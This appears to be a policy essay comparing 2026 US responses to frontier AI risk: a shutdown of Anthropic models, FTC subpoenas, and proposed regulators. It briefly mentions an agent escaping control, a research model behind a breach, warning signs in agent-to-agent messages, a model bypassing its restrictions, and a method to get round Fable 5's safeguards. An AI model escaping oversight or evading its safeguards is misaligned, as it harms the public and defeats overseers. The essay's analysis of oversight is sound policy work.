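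This is the year's strongest case for discretion, and for some secrecy. Once someone publishes a way to break encryption, nobody can take it back. A legislature would have struggled to write a rule in advance about which mathematical research to pause, and the companies apparently came forward without an order. But a pause would have had drawbacks too. The companies argue that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act, and they point out that laboratories outside the United States also do research. A long pause could leave the first discovery to someone who doesn't report it.

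### The FTC's subpoenas

On October 14, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands for documents, as first reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). Each demand ran to more than 50 pages and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News) linked the demands to growing public concern about frontier models. The FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on October 26, the same day the company was presenting its planned share offering to investors, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026).

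The FTC has broad power to investigate "unfair or deceptive" practices in most of the economy. Congress didn't write that phrase with runaway agents in mind, but decades of cases have made its meaning a good deal clearer, much as Kaplow would predict. If a company refuses a demand for documents, the FTC has to ask a court to enforce it. The demand also doesn't take the company's products off the market during the investigation.

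Consumer protection law fits this problem poorly. A company that breaks its published safety promises may have deceived its customers, but the people most at risk from an escaped agent are often not customers. The FTC also sent its demands about three months after the Hugging Face breach, so they could help establish what went wrong but could not have prevented it.

### Too much power, or too little procedure?

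Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls the government's approach "a licensing system in disguise". In *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI* (2026), he opposes even an open licensing system like the one the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) runs for medicines, because he expects it to bring regulatory capture, political favouritism and legal uncertainty, but he suggests the hidden version may be worse. A regulator like the FDA must decide on technical grounds within limits Congress has set, publish its reasoning and allow appeals. In June, nobody outside the government and the companies knew what had made the models too dangerous to release, or what would make them safe enough.

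Londoño's criticism of the procedure is convincing. He is less convincing when he says the episode shows that companies that skip the voluntary tests will probably face retaliation. Anthropic had let the government test Fable's safeguards before the launch, and this gave it little protection. Fox Business reports that officials had told the company its launch would be the first test of the new executive order. On June 12, the agencies still had seven weeks to write the framework that the company was supposedly failing to respect.

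People with very different views called for legislation. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent and fair statutory process. Rozenshtein wanted Congress to set meaningful standards if Washington intends to switch models on and off, and Rasser wanted a new agency to do this. Londoño also asked Congress for a statute, but one confined to significant risks. Just Security was more doubtful that a mandatory system would help, because large companies already gain from shaping officials' discretion and a formal system could lock in their advantage. The unpublished framework supports the first claim, but whether a formal system would lock in that advantage depends heavily on how Congress writes the law.

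Defenders of the shutdown argue that it was urgent. If anyone could have used Fable 5 to get the full hacking abilities of Mythos 5, each extra day online might have allowed serious attacks, and a public hearing would have publicised the method. This is a good argument for acting first and explaining afterwards, but not for making Anthropic wait for specific written reasons. If the order had taken effect immediately but lapsed after three days unless officials supplied such reasons, the public would have had the same protection over the first weekend, and a mistaken shutdown would have ended on June 15 instead of June 30.

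The table compares the year's interventions. It treats a standard as published only if an outsider could have read it at the time.

| Intervention | Legal power used | Published standard | Written reasons | Way to appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 order | Export control law | None for access to AI models | A letter without specifics | Lawsuit; controls ended before any ruling |
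| GPT-5.6 request | None reported; voluntary | None | None made public | None, because there was no order |
| Review framework | Executive order; voluntary | Withheld | Unknown | Unknown |
| Cryptography request | None reported | None | None made public | None, because there was no known order |
| FTC subpoenas | Consumer protection law | General, but with many past cases | Written demands | Court review before enforcement |

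The FTC has the broadest legal mandate in the table, but its demands for documents caused the least disruption, partly because they are much milder than closing a product. Still, this suggests that broad authority and arbitrary treatment are separate problems.

The export power, by contrast, did extra damage because it was too narrow. It covered only foreign users, so Commerce could not directly order the better filter for one kind of request that eventually settled the matter. Restricting foreigners also cut off Americans. Nineteenth-century bank officials had a similar problem because they could only close a bank or leave it alone, though they usually chose to do nothing. A law that let officials order smaller fixes would give them more kinds of power and might well lead to less harm.

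A published standard would probably have helped more than anything else. After the shutdown, Anthropic began to draft one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It would score a way around a model's safeguards on four criteria:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond what existing tools allow
- how many different hacking tasks it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily other people could find it.

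These companies have an interest in a lenient scale, so a regulator should not simply adopt theirs. But the first two criteria cover what the two sides needed to settle on June 12. If weaker models could do the same thing, the score would be low and a recall would be hard to justify. If the method gave access to the full abilities of Mythos 5, as officials claimed, it would be high.

Without a standard, nobody could rule out a political motive either. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order, and Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans for similar controls on comparable models. The request to OpenAI two weeks later is some evidence that officials did not single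 out Anthropic, but Anthropic had received an order rather than a request. That difference might have reflected the models, the companies' behaviour or old grudges, and written reasons would have made a grudge harder to hide.

An appeal would have helped only if it was very fast. Legion filed its suit 11 days after the order, and the dispute was over a week later. A statute does not automatically solve this problem. Under the FRONTIER Act, a provisional order could last up to 45 days, more than twice as long as the June shutdown, although the company could demand a hearing during that time.

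Secrecy is hardest to avoid in cases like the cryptography research, where a full explanation could help an attacker. Officials could still tell the company in writing what they want, under what authority and for how long. A judge could review the request in secret, as a US court already does with surveillance applications.

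## Can narrow rules and broad supervision be combined?

Any law on frontier AI has to assign at least five jobs: setting safety standards, checking whether companies meet them, stopping deployments, paying the costs, and hearing appeals. A government can give these jobs to different bodies and allow each a different amount of discretion. For example, it might let officials inspect anything inside a company but stop a release only on grounds listed in a statute. In the June shutdown, officials had almost the opposite powers. They had no legal right to inspect Anthropic's models but could cut off access without a published standard.

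### What American law allows

Congress used to protect some agencies from politics by letting the president dismiss their leaders only for good cause. According to *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026), the president can now remove them at will, since *Trump v. Slaughter*. A statute can still give an agency's head a six-year term, but a president who dislikes a decision can end the term early.

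The private nondelegation doctrine also limits what powers Congress can give to private bodies. A private organisation's rules can't take effect until the government approves them. Thomas adds that some courts have indicated the government must also be able to edit the rules, and that giving a private body sole power to enforce them would raise similar problems.

These limits conflict. A private board can operate outside the president's direct control, but it can exercise public power only if government officials keep real control over what it does, and the president controls those officials.

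Officials probably also need clear permission from Congress before they restrict frontier models, so any design that lets them compel a company to hold back a model needs a statute to be legally secure. Rasser points out that the major questions doctrine, which Legion invoked in its lawsuit, was central to the Supreme Court's February decision against the administration's emergency tariffs.

### A self-regulator on the model of FINRA

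A self-regulatory organisation is a private industry body that writes and enforces binding rules for its members under a government agency's control. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which the SEC supervises, does this for American brokerage firms. Congress has approved similar arrangements for futures trading, the electricity grid and horse racing.

Thomas, a Harvard law graduate, gives the most detailed design for AI. Every developer with a model trained on at least 10^26 operations would have to join an organisation. Its technical staff would draft the rules, and separate enforcement staff would inspect companies at every stage from the choice of training data to monitoring after release. A model would have to pass safety tests before anyone, including the developer's own employees, could use it.

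A government supervisor, built from part of CAISI, would have to approve each rule. It could request a rule on a particular subject by a deadline and write its own if the response was inadequate. Thomas hopes this threat would stop the organisation from writing one set of rules and then doing nothing. The organisation would handle lighter penalties, such as extra testing, while the supervisor would concentrate on large fines and suspensions of released models. A company could appeal to the organisation's board, then to the supervisor, and then to a federal court.

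The money would come from a levy on companies that provide computing power. If the levy applied to $100 billion of annual spending, a rate of 0.1% would raise $100 million a year. That would pay 100 engineers $1 million a year each, the benchmark Thomas uses. The levy would also make the organisation less dependent on any single developer.

The board matters most, because it would approve the rules and decide disputes. Thomas wants independent governors to outnumber industry governors by two or three, much as FINRA has 12 public governors and 10 from industry. That margin is fairly thin, because industry governors voting together would need only two independents to win. New independent governors would also need majority support from the industry governors, so the industry could block a critic, and each independent seat left empty would weaken the independent majority. A statute could prevent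 this by keeping governors in office until their successors arrive.

Thomas argues that such a board could resist political pressure better than an agency, because the president couldn't remove its members. But the PCAOB is also a private body, and the SEC still replaced most of its board and cut its budget. Thomas would guard against removals by letting only the board remove its own members, but the supervisor would still approve the budget.

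#### Google, Hassabis and the Bessent plan

Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposes a looser version called a "frontier AI regulatory organization" (FARO). Its board would include independent directors and industry representatives, and a government agency could veto its decisions. Before releasing a materially new model, a company would attest that it had followed its own safety plan.

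A professional audit firm would check this claim once a year using predefined sets of documents. The company could respond to the findings before the report became final, and the report would go confidentially to the FARO. Audits against common technical standards would come later. The paper doesn't explain who could stop a release or how a company could appeal.

In July, Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, made a related proposal in a personal essay, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. Companies would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of hacking, biological and deceptive abilities, according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Participation would be voluntary at first, then required for US deployment once the process had been shown to work. The industry would pay, and a board of independent technical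 experts would review the models.

The new body could also coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the dangers grew, as Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports. Competitors who agree to slow down risk breaking antitrust law, so a slowdown would probably need an exemption like the one Thomas wants for safety coordination.

Days after the essay appeared, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC. According to the story, which Claims Journal carried as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles was reviewing the plan and Trump had not yet seen it. The plan would have given AI companies and Wall Street firms a larger role in setting standards. It was unclear who would fund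 the regulator or what tests it would run. Thomas thinks the SEC knows how to oversee self-regulators but lacks the technical skill and security clearances to judge models.

The administration has since announced lighter measures. When it unveiled the White House Accord in September, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). In October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Bessent as a member (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Neither is a FINRA-style body, and it is unclear whether the administration is still considering the July plan.

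Bessent has also said that the government will not be a "liability shield" for AI companies (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity, Scott Bessent says hyperscalers*). A self-regulator could become such a shield if companies could cite its approval as a defence in court.

### Government examiners first, private verifiers later

ARI would keep the most important decisions inside government. Under its August 2026 framework, a federal regulator would set minimum standards for five kinds of risk: weapons of mass destruction and explosives, hacking, automated AI research, large-scale manipulation, and loss of control. Companies could advise on these standards but would not write them. The regulator would update the standards on a fixed cycle and could never reduce the margin of safety they provide.

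Officials would check both whether a company follows its plan and whether the plan meets the standards. One team would test models, while another, like the Federal Reserve's permanent teams at large banks, would examine the company's practices. Each team could catch problems the other missed. The testers might find that a model had crossed a danger threshold without the company responding, and the examiners might find that the company had never run its own tests.

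Private verifiers would take part only if the government certified that there were enough qualified ones for a particular kind of risk. Officials and a verifier chosen by the developer would then each examine the developer for that risk. In a final phase, a second verifier, chosen by the government, could take over most of the officials' examinations. Officials would still conduct some examinations and would always decide whether a developer's plan was adequate. A marked difference between two examinations would trigger a review, somewhat like the re-checks in Gujarat. Developers would pay the verifiers through a fund run by the regulator, and no verifier could earn more than a set share of its revenue from any one developer.

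In an emergency, senior officials could order a company to stop developing, using or selling a model. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

In most cases, ARI expects companies to stop under conditions they have already written into their plans. A company would also have to pause during any dispute over whether a safeguard was adequate. ARI sets no deadline for settling these disputes, so an official might delay a model for months without having to convince a judge. A time limit like the one on emergency orders would fix this.

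The scheme would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it. States could set stricter requirements in the meantime, and passing an examination would not protect a company from lawsuits.

### A statutory review agency

Rasser's agency would also be part of the government, but would concentrate on reviewing models before release. He separates two problems that officials faced together in June, which were finding out whether a model is dangerous and having the legal power to act if it is. Officials would have to fall back on export controls if the agency could only evaluate models, and would have to rely on one company's claims about another if they had legal power but no evaluator.

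Congress would therefore create the agency and give it limited power to impose the graded remedies described earlier. In an emergency, the agency could act after its 72-hour review, but its order would lapse unless the agency issued a full written decision within 30 days. Courts could review the result.

To limit capture, Rasser wants fixed and staggered terms for the agency's leaders, unclassified findings, cooling-off periods, several competing private evaluators and a date by which Congress must renew the agency. Fixed terms would protect the leaders less if Thomas is right about the president's power to remove them. The other measures don't depend on the leaders' independence, and written findings would make political interference easier to see.

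Rasser wants Congress to fund the agency, so Thomas's levy would not suit Rasser, while Thomas considers congressional funding unstable. A levy that Congress fixes by statute would partly satisfy both, since neither the companies nor Congress in a yearly budget fight could easily reduce it.

### Building knowledge before restricting anything

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) propose combining narrow rules and broad supervision in stages, gathering information and building expertise first and adding most restrictions later. Taxpayers would bear most of the cost. Winter and Bullock write that an abandoned federal reporting rule would have required about five companies to each send one email every few months.

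Some of their measures would help with problems that the state laws leave open. California's SB 53, for example, protects only whistleblowers whose job involves assessing or managing catastrophic risks, so the hypothetical engineer who noticed a model bypassing its restrictions might not qualify. Winter and Bullock support a federal bill that would protect anyone at an AI company who tells the government about a substantial and specific danger, even if nobody has broken the law.

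They would also let a regulator decide which models count as "frontier". SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost over $100 million to train. Months after its veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run had apparently cost less than $6 million. A regulator could have changed the threshold much faster than a legislature.

Winter and Bullock leave out new emergency powers because a government could use them against its political enemies. They wrote in April, and the lack of a new power didn't prevent the June shutdown, a drastic intervention under an old law. Officials might still use a purpose-built power more often.

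Their plan also lacks a clear point for moving from preparation to restriction. The if-then rules they suggest would help with dangers people can describe in advance. For other dangers, officials would have to recognise the moment themselves and then persuade a legislature to act.

### How OpenAI's and Anthropic's proposals differ

OpenAI and Anthropic published federal proposals in June 2026, before the Hugging Face breach. Both proposals would require outside checks, but they differ on whether a government agency could stop a release.

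OpenAI wants Congress to base a national law on the state laws and to fund CAISI as a permanent institution. Once CAISI had enough capacity, it would have to evaluate the most capable models before public release. The June proposal would not let CAISI stop a release, although Pielemeier and colleagues say OpenAI has not addressed this question. CAISI could recommend safeguards, and the company would have to publish the findings and its response, but the company would decide whether to release the model.

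If CAISI missed its deadline, even for lack of staff, the company could release the model without penalty. A Congress that disliked the law could therefore weaken it by keeping CAISI understaffed, without repealing it. The proposal also limits incident reports to "deployed models". Unless that term includes internal use, the requirement could have excluded the research model behind the Hugging Face breach.

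The proposal in Anthropic (2026) would cover models above 10^25 operations from companies that earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research. An independent evaluator would review each company's published assessment of its risks and could publish its disagreements. A government agency could seek fines, block further releases or restrict a model already in use.

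Anthropic suggests several ways legislators could limit this power. They could make the agency go to court for each remedy, or let it act only on listed violations, such as a missing report or a finding by the developer or evaluator that a model poses a significant catastrophic risk. The second option would protect companies from arbitrary officials, but the agency might be unable to act if it saw a danger the evaluator had missed. The choice of evaluator would therefore matter a great deal. Anthropic suggests rating evaluators and assigning the best ones at random, particularly in high-stakes cases.

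The table compares the designs.

| Design | Sets standards | Checks | Can stop a deployment | Pays | Appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA-style body (Thomas) | Industry body, with a supervisor's approval | The body's examiners | The body, if a model fails its tests; the supervisor after release | Computing providers | Body's board, supervisor, then federal court |
| FARO (Google) | Industry body, subject to a government veto | Audit firms | Not specified | Industry | Not specified |
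| Government examiners (ARI) | Federal regulator | Officials; private verifiers later | Officials, with court approval beyond 72 hours; automatic pause in disputes | Government for its examiners; developers for verifiers | Court review of emergency orders |
| Review agency (Rasser) | Agency, within limits set by Congress | Agency and accredited evaluators | Agency, temporarily | Congress | Courts |
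| Radical optionality (Winter and Bullock) | Mostly companies for now | Government testers; auditors later | No new power | Mostly taxpayers | Little to appeal |
| CAISI evaluations (OpenAI) | Congress and CAISI | CAISI and outside auditors | Only the developer | Congress funds CAISI | Not specified |
| Independent evaluation (Anthropic) | Developers, within statutory requirements | Independent evaluators | Agency or court, depending on the option | Developers or a pooled fund | Expedited court review |

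The FRONTIER Act, with its licensed verifiers and emergency orders, is another such mixture.

### Would these designs avoid the old failures?

No design does well on all five of the causes behind the supervisory failures at Silicon Valley Bank, Boeing, Deepwater Horizon and Madoff's firm.

The warning signs at OpenAI in late May are a useful test of how each proposal would handle *missing information*. Thomas's inspectors and ARI's permanent teams would have had the best chance of finding them, because both would examine internal models. Google's auditors would probably have missed them, since messages between agents are unlikely to appear in a standard set of documents. Rasser's review begins when a release is near, and OpenAI never meant to release the model mainly responsible. Anthropic's evaluators would look at riskier internal models, but companies would have to publish risk reports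 only every six months. OpenAI's periodic assessments would also cover internal use, though OpenAI doesn't say how often they would take place. Winter and Bullock rely mostly on someone inside the company to recognise and report the problem.

*Inaction* was the most common serious cause, so the default when officials hesitate matters. Under ARI's framework, a disputed safeguard means a pause, so delay favours caution. Under Rasser's and OpenAI's proposals, the default favours the company if officials miss a deadline. That protects companies from idle or hostile officials, but it would not have hurried the supervisors at Silicon Valley Bank. A legislature could vary the default by severity, with a short automatic pause for the worst dangers and automatic permission for the rest.

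Thomas would give both the self-regulator and its supervisor the power to enforce rules. He expects the self-regulator to act first to keep the initiative, but each could wait for the other, as may have happened when two agencies shared responsibility for Silicon Valley Bank. Under radical optionality, officials might see a danger clearly but lack the power to respond.

ARI limits *delegation* most, because officials would always judge whether a company's plan was adequate. Google delegates the most, at least until common standards exist. Thomas's inspectors would work for the self-regulator, but he would also have licensed "safety officers" inside each company sign off on tests. These officers would be in an uncomfortably similar position to the Boeing employees who acted for the Federal Aviation Administration. They could take their licence to another job and would have a direct line to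 the self-regulator's board, which might help them resist pressure. If companies choose among Rasser's competing evaluators, the evaluators might compete by being lenient. OpenAI's annual auditors and Anthropic's evaluators carry a similar risk, although Anthropic's random assignment would reduce it.

A self-regulator has *conflicting missions* almost by definition, since its members want to sell what it regulates. Government bodies can have them too. Thomas admits that the Commerce Department tends to favour industry, yet he would put the supervisor there, and ARI and OpenAI might both rely on the same department. Rasser also promotes his proposed agency as a way to help American AI sell abroad. If politicians came to judge it by exports, it could have the same mixed incentives as the offshore drilling regulator. Anthropic doesn't address this problem, because it doesn't say which agency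 should hold the powers it proposes.

Thomas's design is probably the best on *skill*, because Congress has never let civil servants earn $1 million a year. Google makes a similar argument for paying market salaries. Rasser, ARI and OpenAI would rely on special government pay and hiring rules. Winter and Bullock add a reserve of private experts whom the government could call on in an emergency. Borrowed experts can help with a specific technical question, but they are less likely to know how a particular company works. Anthropic's proposal would depend on outside evaluators at first and eventually build up government ones.

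### Would the largest companies write the rules?

Critics of self-regulation worry most about who controls the standards. Steele (2026) argues from the history of finance that self-regulatory bodies can play only a narrow role and must not replace a broader framework of public regulation. Nguyen and colleagues compare industry-funded evaluators to credit rating agencies before the 2008 crisis, which took fees from the companies whose bonds they rated. They also warn that public members of a board can gradually acquire conflicts of interest, even if they formally outnumber industry members.

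Companies can influence a new oversight body before it has a board, by shaping which problems it covers. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* argues that Google is helping to define what counts as an AI problem. A body that measures only hacking and weapons risks may do that well while nobody measures the harms its members would prefer to ignore. But a narrow remit helps keep staff focused on catastrophes, so this criticism is stronger if the new body displaces other regulators than if it works alongside them.

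Thomas replies that members would want their rivals scrutinised. Any rule costs some companies more than others, so at least one developer will usually favour enforcing it. This is plausible for disputes between large developers, but they could agree on rules that smaller competitors can't afford. A testing rule that cost every developer $50 million a year would take up 0.5% of spending at a company that spends $10 billion on AI development, but 5% at one that spends $1 billion. Thomas would let smaller developers vote and would have the government supervisor decide who must join, which would reduce this danger but not remove it.

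Rasser argues that a formal agency would be less exposed to capture than the arrangements of June 2026. He calls that month's shutdown, which began with a competitor's private report, "the very definition of capture". The comparison is fair, but it gives no reason to prefer a body that companies help to run over one that they don't.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest using only neutral funds to define "safe" and "tested", and industry money to build shared testing tools. This would remove one source of industry influence, but most of the people who can test frontier models work in the private sector and bring its assumptions with them. It would make sense for an industry body to write technical rules, such as how to isolate an agent during a test, while public officials decide how much risk is acceptable. Officials could then use companies' expertise without letting companies set the limit on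 their own conduct.
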